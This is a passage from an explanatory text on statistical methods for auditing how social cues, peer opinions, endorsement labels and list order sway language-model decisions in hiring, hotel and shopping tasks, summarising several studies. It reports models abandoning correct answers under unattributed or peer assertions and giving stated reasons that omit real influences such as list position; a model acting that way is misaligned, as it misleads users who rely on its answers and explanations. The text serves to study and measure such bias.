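This rate can be high even if the challenge has no effect. Suppose a model answers each question correctly in 60% of attempts, and the tester keeps only the questions it got right the first time. If the second attempt were independent of the first, 40% of these answers would become wrong even without a challenge. In a real conversation, the model can see its first answer and will usually repeat it more often than that, but not necessarily every time. The right control is a second conversation in which a neutral request, such as "Please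 give your final answer," replaces the challenge. The tester should also count the wrong answers that become right, because a model that revises in both directions has a different fault from one that only gets worse.

A remark in the first prompt tests whether an opinion in the file affects a fresh judgment, while a challenge tests whether the model keeps to a judgment it has already made. A result from one design can't stand in for the other, because the difference can be large. In the Google DeepMind experiment on latitudes, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer after contrary advice more than twice as often when the prompt hid its original answer as when the prompt showed it. An airline needs the first design if it puts panel members' comments in the application file, and the second if its recruiters argue with the model.

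### Counting the flips

Suppose the tester has 200 cases and compares one decision without the remark to one with it. The colleague favors the first candidate in half of the cases and the second in the other half. The results might look like this:

| | With the remark: favored candidate | With the remark: other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the remark: favored candidate** | 70 | 10 |
| **Without the remark: other candidate** | 30 | 90 |

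Across 200 cases, the model chose the colleague's favorite 80 times without the remark and 100 times with it. Thirty decisions switched to the favorite and 10 switched away from it. The net effect is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points, and the gross change is (30 + 10) / 200, or 20% of decisions.

McNemar's test shows whether the net effect could be chance. It ignores the 160 cases where the decision stayed the same, because they say nothing about direction. If the remark had no effect, each of the 40 flips would be equally likely to go either way, so about 20 should go towards the cue. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of flips divided by their sum:

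(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

If the remark had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from about 4 to 16 points, so the remark almost certainly had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

Arcuschin and colleagues use this test for the loan decisions. The 3.7-point difference amounts to about 92 of the 2,500 applications. McNemar's formula and the very low p-value they report imply that roughly 350 decisions differed between the versions, about 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against it. About 14% of decisions therefore changed, much more than the net difference of 3.7 points.

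The test assumes that each case contributes one independent pair of decisions. If the tester ran each version more than once, it is better to calculate how much the remark changed the favored candidate's share of answers in each case, and then analyze those 200 differences.

Testing many cues also produces false positives. Out of 100 cues with no effect, about five will pass a 5% threshold by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of cues tested, which is called the Bonferroni correction. They also check the results in stages and require stronger evidence at the early stages, because stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false positives. These precautions cause them to miss some small effects.

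### Direction and instability

Suppose 20 decisions had flipped towards the cue and 20 away from it. The net effect and McNemar's statistic would both be zero, but the gross change would still be 20%. If plain repeats also change 20% of decisions, we have no evidence that the remark had any effect. If repeats change only 5%, the remark is changing many decisions, but not in a consistent direction.

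In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found something close to the second pattern. They had four models write nearly a million short summaries of invented résumés, changing only the applicant's name, which signaled one of eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three sentences describing the applicant's experience and a fourth assessing how well that experience suited the job. In a simulation, two judge models then used the summaries written by Google's Gemma to score the applicants' fit from 1 to 10.

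When the judges read the résumés themselves, some groups consistently scored higher than others, which is a directional effect. When GPT-4o mini read only the fourth sentence of each summary, the differences between groups were no longer significant, but each applicant's scores varied more from name to name, which an audit that compared only group averages would have missed. The share of applicants whose highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart rose from 5.4% to 14.0%. With a passing score of 6, two names on the same résumé led to different decisions 8.8% of the time, up from 5.6%.

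Some of this variation occurs even when the name stays the same. Nghiem and colleagues ran every summary prompt twice under the same name. One of their measures was how strongly the fourth sentence portrayed the applicant as taking initiative, and they called a change large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between repeats. In the three open-weight models, a new name produced large changes more often than a repeat did, while in GPT-4o mini the two rates were similar. Among the cases where a new name produced a large change, 72% to 88% also showed a large change between repeats under one name, compared with about 20% of all cases. Names therefore mostly amplified differences in cases where the output already varied between repeats.

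An employer can use this finding without knowing the applicants' race or gender. Running each application twice would reveal most of the unstable cases, which a person could then review. Correcting an average bias would not remove this instability, which still matters to applicants because it makes their chances depend on something unrelated to the job.

Repeats can also reveal strong effects that cancel out in the average. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short computer program in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two of the program's parameters. Chance can't explain a difference that large, even in a single case. Repeats would also show whether a colleague's remark consistently helped some pilots and consistently harmed others.

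### How close were the cases?

A cue can change a decision more easily when the case is close. Suppose the remark adds 0.8 to the log-odds that the model chooses the favored candidate. A probability of 50% rises to 69%, but 95% rises only to 98%, and 5% rises to about 10%. The measured effect will therefore be larger when the pilots are evenly matched than when the choice is obvious. Likewise, a model that has a firm preference in most cases will appear less affected by the cue than one that is often undecided, even if the remark shifts the log-odds equally for both.

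Besides their doubts about matching actors, Heckman and Siegelman raised a related objection to discrimination audits, which *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) sets out formally. An employer calls back any applicant whose expected productivity exceeds a threshold. The résumé shows only part of what matters, and the uncertain part may vary more in one group than in another, even if its average is the same in both.

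Suppose its standard deviation is 1 unit in the first group and 1.5 units in the second. If the résumés put the average applicant in each group one unit below the bar, 16% of the first group and 25% of the second will clear it. If they put the average applicant one unit above, the figures become 84% and 75%. The employer applies the same bar to both groups, yet the test shows a gap, and its direction depends on how strong the researcher made the résumés.

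Neumark's correction uses differences in qualifications, because a better résumé changes an applicant's chances less when the uncertain part is more spread out. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. If employers value the same qualifications equally in both groups, this implies a wider spread for Black applicants. Most applicants in the study fell below the callback threshold, where a wider spread raises the chance of a callback, so under this model the raw gap would understate discrimination.

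The correction depends on that assumption of equal value. An employer who gives less credit for a Black applicant's qualifications would produce the same pattern. If the résumés vary in several qualifications, the researcher can partly check the assumption, because a difference in spread should shrink every qualification's effect by the same factor. The method also assumes a particular shape for the distribution of the uncertain part.

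Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten existing studies with suitable data. The findings of discrimination in housing held up. In the labor market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

Something similar can happen with a language model if a cue makes its decisions less consistent. Suppose a colleague's long, confusing remark moves every probability closer to 50%. A candidate with a 10% chance might rise to 25%, and one with a 90% chance might fall to 75%. The model would seem to defer to the colleague if the tester only used cases where the colleague favored the weaker candidate, and to defy the colleague if the tester only used cases where the colleague favored the stronger one. A tester who uses both kinds of case can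 see that the remark only added noise.

People who test models can deal with the problem more directly than Neumark could, because they can easily add cases and repeat them. They can vary the candidates' strengths from hopeless to outstanding, estimate the baseline probability for each case from repeated answers, and report the cue's effect separately for close and clear cases. If the model gives ratings, they can also check how the result changes with the passing score. When Gaebler and colleagues did this, hiring rates differed between groups by a few percentage points, and the largest differences appeared at the highest passing scores. An airline that hires only the top-rated pilots should therefore run its test with a similarly high passing score.

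## How does a conjoint experiment weigh a cue against the facts of a case?

A paired test leaves the facts of the case unchanged, so weighing a colleague's remark against them requires an experiment that varies both.

### The average marginal component effect

Suppose a model reads one pilot's file at a time and decides whether to shortlist the pilot. The tester randomly makes each file weak or strong, and randomly includes or omits a favorable remark from a colleague. After many runs, the model has shortlisted these shares of the files:

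| | Weak file | Strong file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No remark** | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| **Favorable remark** | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| **Average** | 35% | 75% | 55% |

The remark adds 30 points to a weak file and 10 to a strong one, an average of 20. Replacing a weak file with a strong one adds 50 points without the remark and 30 with it, an average of 40. These averages are the average marginal component effects (AMCEs) of the remark and of the file's strength. On average, the remark has half the effect of replacing a weak file with a strong one.

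In symbols, let Y(r, f) be the probability that the model shortlists a file with remark r and strength f. The AMCE of the remark is

AMCE = E[Y(remark, f) − Y(no remark, f)]

where E means the average over file strengths, in the proportions that the experiment uses. In a larger experiment, f stands for all the other attributes together. The result depends on those proportions: if 80% of the files were weak, the remark's AMCE would be 26 points.

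The formula compares each file with itself, as a paired test does, but a conjoint experiment usually shows each file only once. Random assignment gives the files with a remark and the files without one the same mix of weak and strong cases, so the tester can subtract one group's average from the other's: 65% − 45% = 20 points.

Ordinary hiring records wouldn't allow this. Suppose colleagues mostly praise good pilots, so that 80% of the files with a remark are strong, compared with 20% of those without. The model would then shortlist 74% of the files with a remark and 30% of those without. This 44-point gap is more than double the remark's true effect, because the files with a remark are also stronger on average.

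A regression estimates all the AMCEs at once. The equation that best fits the table is

shortlisting rate = 25 + 20 × remark + 40 × strong file

where each variable is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The equation predicts 25% for a weak file with no remark, although the true rate is 20%, and it is 5 points off in the other three cells too, because it assumes that the remark adds the same amount to every file. The coefficients are nevertheless exactly the AMCEs. Molitor and colleagues include a proof that this holds whenever the attributes are independently randomized, however they combine in the decision. The proof assumes that earlier tasks don't affect later ones, which is easy to ensure with a model by using separate calls. It also assumes that the order of the profiles doesn't matter. Models often violate this second assumption, so a tester has to randomize the order and measure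 its effect too.

### Marginal means, choices and ratings

The 65% and 45% in the table are marginal means. A marginal mean is the average rate at which the model chooses profiles with a given feature, whatever their other features. An AMCE is the difference between two marginal means, so it doesn't show how high either one is. A 20-point AMCE could be a rise from 45% to 65% or from 5% to 25%. For this reason, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 14,239 people each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, focuses on marginal means and reports the AMCEs in a supplement.

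The numbers also depend on whether the model judges each pilot separately or chooses between two. In the shortlisting example, it can accept every pilot or none. If it must choose one of two pilots, the overall average is always 50%, and both pilots may have a favorable remark. Suppose a pilot with a remark beats a pilot without one 70% of the time, averaged over everything else in their files. When both or neither have a remark, each wins half the time. The marginal mean is then 60% with the remark (the average of 70% and 50%) and 40% without it (the average of 30% and 50%). The AMCE is 20 points, although the gap is 40 points (70% to 30%) when only one pilot has a remark.

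Readers can easily confuse these two figures. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, recommend treating the pair as the unit of analysis, which lets a researcher report the 70% directly. This also avoids counting one decision twice, because choosing the first pilot means rejecting the second.

Ratings carry more information than choices. A forced choice cannot show that the model would rate both pilots unfit to fly, and it may fail to detect a cue too weak to change which pilot is chosen. But a cue that raises a rating from 4.2 to 4.4 may never affect who gets the job. Some experiments collect both. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two automated hiring systems in each of eight tasks and to rate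 each system on a five-point scale. Involving a human in the decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 27 percentage points. Cutting the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% raised that chance by 28.5 percentage points, so the two improvements mattered about equally to the job seekers.

### A hotel audit of twelve models

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, applied the method to models acting as travel assistants. They tested four open-weight models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B, Phi-3 mini and Mixtral 8x7B), GPT-4o mini, three Gemini models from 1.5 Pro to 2.0 Pro, and four Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The set includes both models from 2024 and some of the newest available in June 2026. Two of the researchers work for a travel company, which also provided the computing resources.

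Each prompt contained a traveler's request and short descriptions of five invented hotels, all with four stars and near the city center. The researchers randomized seven attributes of each hotel and its position in the list. They used three travelers (a business traveler, a family on a budget and a couple who care about sustainability) and nine wordings of the request. Each model chose from 112 sets of hotels for each combination of traveler and wording, making 3,024 choices in total. The researchers fixed the design and the analysis before collecting these data.

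Averaged over all twelve models, the results were:

| Change to a hotel | Effect on its chance of recommendation | Equivalent in price per night |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points | $126 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 points | |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 points | $46 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points | $33 |
| First in the list instead of later | +2.9 points | $12 |
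| Part of a chain instead of independent | −1.8 points | −$7 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 points | $6 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 points | $0.50 |

The models recommended one hotel in five, so a hotel's average chance of being recommended was 20%. The rating effects therefore imply marginal means of about 6% for a hotel rated 3.9, 16% for one rated 4.3 and 38% for one rated 4.7.

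Guest ratings and review counts are social cues because they report what other people thought or did, but they are relevant to choosing a hotel. A hotel's position in the list is irrelevant because the order is random. Position had a small average effect, but it was larger than the effect of chain membership or a recent review.

The last column converts the effects into money. Raising the price by $120 lost a hotel 30 points, or about a quarter of a point per dollar. Being first in the list was worth 2.9 points, or about $12 (2.9 / 0.25). This assumes every dollar matters equally, but the first $60 of the increase lost a hotel 21.4 points and the next $60 only 8.7. At those two rates, first place would be worth about $8 a night for a cheap hotel and $20 for an expensive one. The $126 for a top rating is also larger than any price difference in the experiment. The dollar figures are therefore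 best read as a common scale for comparing effects. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that comparing effects in their own study does not show the rate at which people would trade one feature for another.

The researchers used an equivalence test to support the claim that management replies have no meaningful effect. Failing to find an effect isn't enough, because a small or noisy experiment can miss large effects too. Before collecting the data, they decided that an effect smaller than 1.5 points in either direction wouldn't matter. The estimate was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.7, so they could rule out effects above +1.5 or below −1.5. An ordinary significance test checks only whether an effect differs from zero. The effect of a recent review almost certainly does, since its interval runs from 0.9 to 2.2 points, but the data don't settle whether it is big enough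 to matter.

Effects varied so much across the twelve models that an average may not describe any of them. The effect of the environmental certificate ranged from 0.2 points in one model to 29.9 in another. List order had almost no effect in most models, but in Gemini 2.0 Flash it gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points, nearly as large as the average effect of a top rating.

Each model also gave a reason for its choice, so Baig and colleagues could compare the attributes it mentioned with the attributes that influenced its choice. They calculated each attribute's share of the total influence by dividing its largest effect by the sum of the largest effects of all attributes. List position had a 4.1% share, but no more than 0.7% of the reasons mentioned it. Chain membership had a 2% share, yet one model mentioned the brand in 55% of its reasons. When attributes were ranked by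 how often a model mentioned them and by how much they influenced it, the two rankings had a correlation of between 0.59 and 0.85. The reasons were therefore a fair guide to the main factors, but they rarely revealed the influence of list position, which was irrelevant to the choice. The shares also depend on the attribute values that the researchers picked. Price would probably have had a much smaller share if prices had ranged only from $129 to $149.

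The estimates changed little when the researchers reworded the request, lowered the temperature to zero, presented the hotels as search results or asked for the reason before the choice. As a check, the researchers also randomly assigned neutral hotel names, such as Hotel Arden, which they expected to have no influence, but the names had a small, statistically significant effect. The researchers also count their prediction that chain membership helps a hotel as confirmed, although the estimated effect is negative. Their test can detect that an attribute matters, but not whether it helps or hurts.

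### Do agents follow the crowd more than people do?

Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, tested a cue that, unlike any of the hotel attributes, directly stated what a person's friends prefer. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, models from 2023 and 2024, to repeat two conjoint experiments that some of them had earlier run with about 300 Americans each. In one, participants chose among three policies for capturing and storing carbon dioxide, or rejected all three. The policies differed in features such as cost, start date, distance from homes and the percentage of the participant's friends who supported them, from 1% to 98%. The other experiment concerned messaging apps and the percentage of friends who already used them. For each participant with complete data, the researchers created an agent by giving the model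 that person's age, education, income and similar details.

They used the choices to estimate each agent's threshold, the smallest share of friends whose support would lead it to adopt the policy or app. The method assumes that an option's appeal rises linearly with the share of friends who support it. Suppose a policy's other features leave it 2 units less appealing than rejecting all the policies, and every 10% of friends adds half a unit. The agent will then support the policy once 40% of its friends do. If every 10% adds a full unit, the threshold falls to 20%. An agent can therefore have a low threshold either because it gives more weight to its friends' support or because the policy's other features make it more appealing to that agent.

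In the policy experiment, friends' support accounted for 51.4% of the influence on GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices, 32.4% on Gemini's and 12.8% on people's. People gave more weight to almost every other attribute. In the app experiment, where an app is of little use without friends on it, the share of friends was the most important attribute for both people and models. The agents generally had lower thresholds than people in both experiments. Hitz and colleagues then simulated how adoption would spread through real social networks, starting from a randomly chosen 1% of members. Replacing 20% of the people with GPT agents multiplied support for the policies by 1.14 and the number of people and agents switching to a new app by 2.22.

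The experiment provides good evidence that the two models exaggerated the influence of friends when they imitated survey respondents, which is a reason for caution about replacing survey participants with models. It is weaker evidence about a model that makes decisions in its own role, such as screening pilots. The models are also old, and the simulations assume that each agent's threshold stays fixed while adoption spreads.

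In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shop on a user's behalf. The agent had two product pages open in a mock online store and had to put one of the products in the cart. Before the agent saw the pages, the researchers' software, ABxLab, added a line below the title of one product or neither. The ten lines included "This product is a best seller!", a recommendation by experts in the field, and a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick.

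The experiment used 50 pairs of products with similar ratings and prices. The researchers then repeated it with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after making the prices equal too. The table lists the average effect of the added line, in points, for some of the models.

| | Similar products | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 44 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 34 | 62 |
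| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| People | 10 | not tested | not tested |

The label mattered most when the ratings and prices gave the agent no reason to prefer either product. A shopper who gives the label any weight could then reasonably choose the labeled product every time, so the 53 points for GPT-5 show that the model uses the label to break ties. The 13 points in the first column better indicate how much the label matters when the products really differ. GPT-5 was 62 points more likely to choose a product if it had the higher rating, even though the ratings in these pairs differed by at most 10 on a scale of 100.

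Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. But their 30 human participants, who made 50 decisions each, saw only the similar products, and for those products the added lines affected nine of the 17 models less than they affected people. The models responded much more strongly than people to ratings. A higher rating had an effect of 81 points on OpenAI's o4-mini and 5 points on people, though the human effect was too small to distinguish from zero with so few participants.

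The averages in the table also combine very different lines. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real discount that a sensible shopper should consider, and "Final sale" is a real drawback. Averaged over the models, the Wirecutter line had the largest effect, followed by the discount and then the best-seller line. The weight of a label also depended heavily on instructions. When the researchers told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of expert labels nearly disappeared. When the researchers said that the user valued expert recommendations highly, the models followed the labels almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating.

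A strong position effect can hide a cue's influence. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose whichever product it viewed first. Neither the added lines nor the products' ratings and prices measurably affected its choices, so the result doesn't show that the model resists social cues.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested the labels alongside more facts about each product. Their simulated store, ACES, displays eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the products' positions and varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick," which is the store's own endorsement. Three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each made almost 4,000 choices across eight types of product, such as staplers and washing machines.

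The analysis used a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics. It scores each product by adding up the contributions of its features, and assumes that the chance of choosing a product is proportional to the exponential of its score. The "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to a product's score for Claude Sonnet 4. This multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.9, so a product with a 10% chance rises to 24.3%. The badge raised the same 10% chance to 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, lowering the chance from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model.

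Comparing scores puts the badge on the same scale as the facts. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge had the same effect as about 0.22 extra stars of customer rating, and a seller who had it could raise the price by 92% without losing sales. The figures were about 0.10 stars and 65% for GPT-4.1, and about 0.35 stars and 138% for Gemini. An endorsement by the store may be good evidence of quality in a real shop, so these figures don't by themselves show an error. The effect of position is harder to defend. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% increase for Gemini. The models also preferred different columns, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to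 the top.

Allouah and colleagues had no human participants, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether people would respond less to the badge than models do. In a simpler test, they offered products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. When a model often misses a small factual advantage, labels and position can have more influence on its choice.

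### Direction and intensity

All of these experiments summarize a cue's effect as an average, and political scientists disagree about what such an average means. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that researchers often take a positive AMCE to mean that most people prefer the feature. The AMCE can be positive even when most people prefer the alternative, because it combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity.

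Suppose 60% of voters prefer male candidates, but only let gender decide between candidates who are otherwise equal. The other 40% vote for a woman whenever they can. Candidates usually differ in some other way, so the majority's preference rarely affects its votes, while the minority's almost always does. Being a woman then has a positive AMCE, although most voters prefer men.

*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* replies that the average is meaningful because it measures the change in a candidate's expected share of the vote. The average effect in any experiment, such as a drug trial, combines direction and intensity in the same way. The paper also argues that counting how many voters prefer each option can mislead. Most voters are right-handed and might, if pressed, prefer a right-handed candidate, but this preference would decide hardly any votes, so the AMCE would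 be near zero. Both sides agree that an AMCE doesn't reveal what the majority wants, but they disagree about how often researchers need to know that.

The same problem arises with a single model and many cases. Suppose a colleague's remark lowers a pilot's chance of being hired by 5 points in 80% of cases, perhaps because it sounds like favoritism, and raises it by 60 points in the other 20%. The AMCE is +8 points, although the remark lowers the pilot's chance in most cases. An airline needs this average to predict how many more recommended pilots it will hire, but a pilot deciding whether to ask for a recommendation would also want to know how often it hurts.

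Even a precise estimate near zero therefore shows only that the average effect is weak, as *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out. Its example is the immigration experiment by Hainmueller and Hopkins, where the applicant's country of origin seemed to matter little overall, but highly ethnocentric respondents may have had definite preferences among countries. The equivalence test in the hotel audit has the same limitation, since management replies could still help some hotels and harm others.

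With human participants, researchers can rarely measure much more than average effects, because nobody will answer enough questions to reveal how a feature affects them in each kind of case. Repeated calls solve this problem for a model, but the published experiments mostly use their calls to test new combinations of attributes. This estimates averages efficiently but doesn't show how often a cue helps.

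### Inconsistent answers

People often contradict themselves in conjoint experiments, which affects any comparison between people and models. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published studies and gave respondents the first task again a few moments later, with the positions of the two profiles swapped. Respondents chose the same profile only about three-quarters of the time, compared with the half expected from random choices. Across all their surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition. Answers to ordinary survey questions on similar subjects were more consistent, matching 87% to 97% of the time even a week later.

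The researchers model this as swapping error, in which a respondent has a real preference but sometimes reports the opposite. Let τ be the probability of a swap. Two answers agree if both are correct or both are swapped, so

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

Agreement of 75% implies that τ is about 0.15, so roughly 15% of answers are the reverse of what the respondent prefers. These errors pull every marginal mean towards 50% and multiply every AMCE by 1 − 2τ, about 0.7 here, so a true effect of 20 points appears as 14. Dividing an estimate by 1 − 2τ corrects it and always makes the effect larger. The correction can also change the sign of a difference between groups, because one group may answer less consistently than another. It assumes that the errors are unrelated to what people prefer, and Clayton and colleagues found no sign that reliability varied with the attributes on display.

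If the participants in the ABxLab experiment were as inconsistent as these respondents, correcting for it would raise the estimated effect of the added lines on people from 10 points to about 14. Claude Sonnet 4's 37 points would still be far higher, but GPT-5's 13 would no longer exceed the human figure. Random error has less effect on ratios such as the price equivalents in ACES, because it shrinks the effects of the label and the price together.

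The case for correcting a model's results is less clear. The correction estimates what a respondent would choose without mistakes, but an employer who uses the model gets its actual choices, including the random ones. The uncorrected effect is the right number for predicting those choices, as long as the test uses the same settings as the real system.

A model can also be consistently wrong. In the hotel audit, Baig and colleagues submitted 108 sets of hotels five times each to eleven of the models. The small open-weight models varied somewhat, with Phi-3 mini giving its most common answer 81% of the time. The others chose the same hotel on every repeat, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the 26-point preference for the first hotel in the list. Repeating an identical prompt cannot expose this error, because the model makes it every time. Clayton and colleagues' procedure of swapping the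 positions between repeats would expose it.

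## How far do the opinions of peers and bystanders move a model?

In 2025, Arlinghaus and colleagues found that a unanimous group could reverse almost any hiring choice GPT-4o made. They took four pilot profiles from earlier research on group decisions, each with strengths and weaknesses, and presented every pair in both orders, about 100 times per order. When they told GPT-4o that eight other group members all preferred the candidate it had not chosen, it switched in 1,134 of 1,135 runs (99.9%). When they told it that a single partner disagreed, it switched in 469 of 1,167 runs (40.2%). With no opinions in the prompt, its final choice differed from its first judgment 1.3% of the time.

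The eight colleagues changed GPT-4o's choices even when the model had a strong preference. In the baseline runs, GPT-4o chose one of the four pilots, Profile C, at least 99% of the time against each of the others. Half of the pairings included Profile C, so the colleagues must have reversed hundreds of choices that the model almost always made on its own.

The model may still have been right to switch. If each of the eight colleagues was right 60% of the time and judged independently, Bayes' rule would favor switching unless the model had given its first choice a probability above about 96%. The prompt gave no information about the colleagues' reliability or independence.

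GPT-4o also rated its own reasons on a five-point scale. It rated statements about social pressure higher when a single partner disagreed with it than when the partner agreed (1.66 against 1.19), and statements about the partner being right slightly lower (1.56 against 1.73). Arlinghaus and colleagues take this as a sign that a single partner's influence was mainly normative. But all these ratings are near the bottom of the scale, and models are poor at reporting what changed their answers.

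The researchers recommend asking a model for its assessment before showing it anyone's opinion. In their experiment, GPT-4o switched even after giving its assessment, so asking first only helps an employer who keeps the first answer. The experiment also had no version that favored the other candidate without mentioning any people, so the results don't establish how much of the effect came from the colleagues.

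### How much of the effect needs a speaker?

Telling a model that eight colleagues prefer the other candidate both mentions eight people and suggests a different answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separates the two with a no-source control, which asserts the same answer without attributing it to anyone.

The study used six small open-weight models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The multiple-choice questions came from seven sets of exam and reasoning problems.

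In each trial, the researchers first recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option and counted the most probable one as its answer. They then showed the model that answer, inserted a block of text, asked the question again and recorded the new probabilities. They always took the most probable option instead of sampling, so any change came from the added text. In the main conditions, the block had six lines that all asserted the wrong option to which the model had given the highest probability. The table shows the harmful revision rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

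| Inserted text | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check and give a final answer | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| "Person 1: The answer is B," and so on | 57.4% |
| "The answer is B," with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Named people, such as Alice, who are fairly sure it's B | 66.8% |
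| A panel of expert professors who say it's B | 79.4% |

The rate is 69 points higher with the expert panel than with a plain request to double-check, but 56 of those points appear even when nobody is named. The panel adds 13 points to the no-source rate, and the numbered people reduce it by 9. A researcher who tested only the panel and the plain request might conclude that models conform to experts, but most of the effect doesn't require yielding to other people, which is what "conformity" means.

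Hu and Qu ruled out several simpler explanations. Rewording each of the six lines left the rate at 65.9%, so exact repetition wasn't necessary. Asserting a randomly chosen wrong option instead of the most plausible one lowered the rate only to 60.7%. When two of the models answered without seeing the options, the no-source rate was 75.4%, and the expert panel added only about 2 points.

A further test on the same two models varied the number of lines. A single unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, compared with 51.3% for a single named speaker. With six lines, the rates were 74.7% for one repeated statement and 62.7% for six different speakers. If the models had been responding to the number of people, the six speakers should have overturned more answers than the repeated statement.

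The control may still have an implied speaker, because a chat model may reasonably attribute an unsigned line to whoever wrote the prompt. Other experiments have found that models give extra weight to the user's claims. This could explain why adding "Person 1" made the line less persuasive, since it would attribute the claim to a stranger instead of the user. Hu and Qu use "speaker-free" only to mean that the text names no source. But another of their tests is hard to explain this way. When a short introduction described the same six lines as an unrelated random string, two models still abandoned 52.0% of their correct answers, compared with 97.0% without the introduction. A random string expresses nobody's opinion, so on this account it should have had no effect.

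Part of the 66.5% may also come from disruption, because these small models sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one whatever text comes next. Even when the six unattributed lines gave the correct answer, 25.7% of initially correct answers became wrong, more than with neutral reminders. Most of the effect is still toward the asserted option. When a correct answer became wrong, the probability of that option rose by 79 percentage points on average.

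The models also assigned their new answers an average probability of 92%, so asking for a confidence level would catch few of these errors. When the researchers asked for a justification, the models usually gave reasons related to the question and didn't mention the inserted lines.

Hu and Qu leave testing the largest commercial models to later work. Among the three Qwen models, the larger ones gave in more often, but across model families, size didn't predict how often a model gave in. The 66.5% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to GPT-4o. It does show that the hiring experiment would need a version stating that the other candidate is the better choice without saying who thinks so.

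### Do correct peers help as much as wrong peers harm?

Peers can correct a model as well as mislead it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both effects in four of the same small models, using 2,500 questions. After giving its first answer, each model read short statements from six named peers, who gave an answer but no reasons. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six were right.

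The researchers compared these rates with a baseline in which the peers disagreed. Harmful revision rose 47.3 points, from 15.6% to 62.9%, while beneficial revision rose 18.8 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%. They conclude that peers mislead models much more easily than they correct them. They also note that the two figures come from different questions. Beneficial revision is only possible on questions that the model first got wrong, which are probably harder.

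A bigger problem is that the correct answer had the most votes in the baseline. Three of the six disagreeing peers gave the correct answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Because this baseline already helps the model keep correct answers and fix wrong ones, it makes the harm from wrong peers look larger and the help from correct peers look smaller than a neutral baseline would.

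The no-source experiment used the same pool of questions and had a neutral baseline, the plain request to double-check, after which 10.3% of correct answers became wrong and 7.6% of wrong answers became correct. Subtracting these rates gives a very different result:

| Source of the six lines | Added harm when they are wrong | Added help when they are correct |
|---|---|---|
| No speaker | 56.2 points | 55.5 points |
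| Numbered people | 47.1 points | 47.9 points |
| Named, conversational peers | 56.5 points | 55.8 points |
| Expert panel | 69.1 points | 70.8 points |

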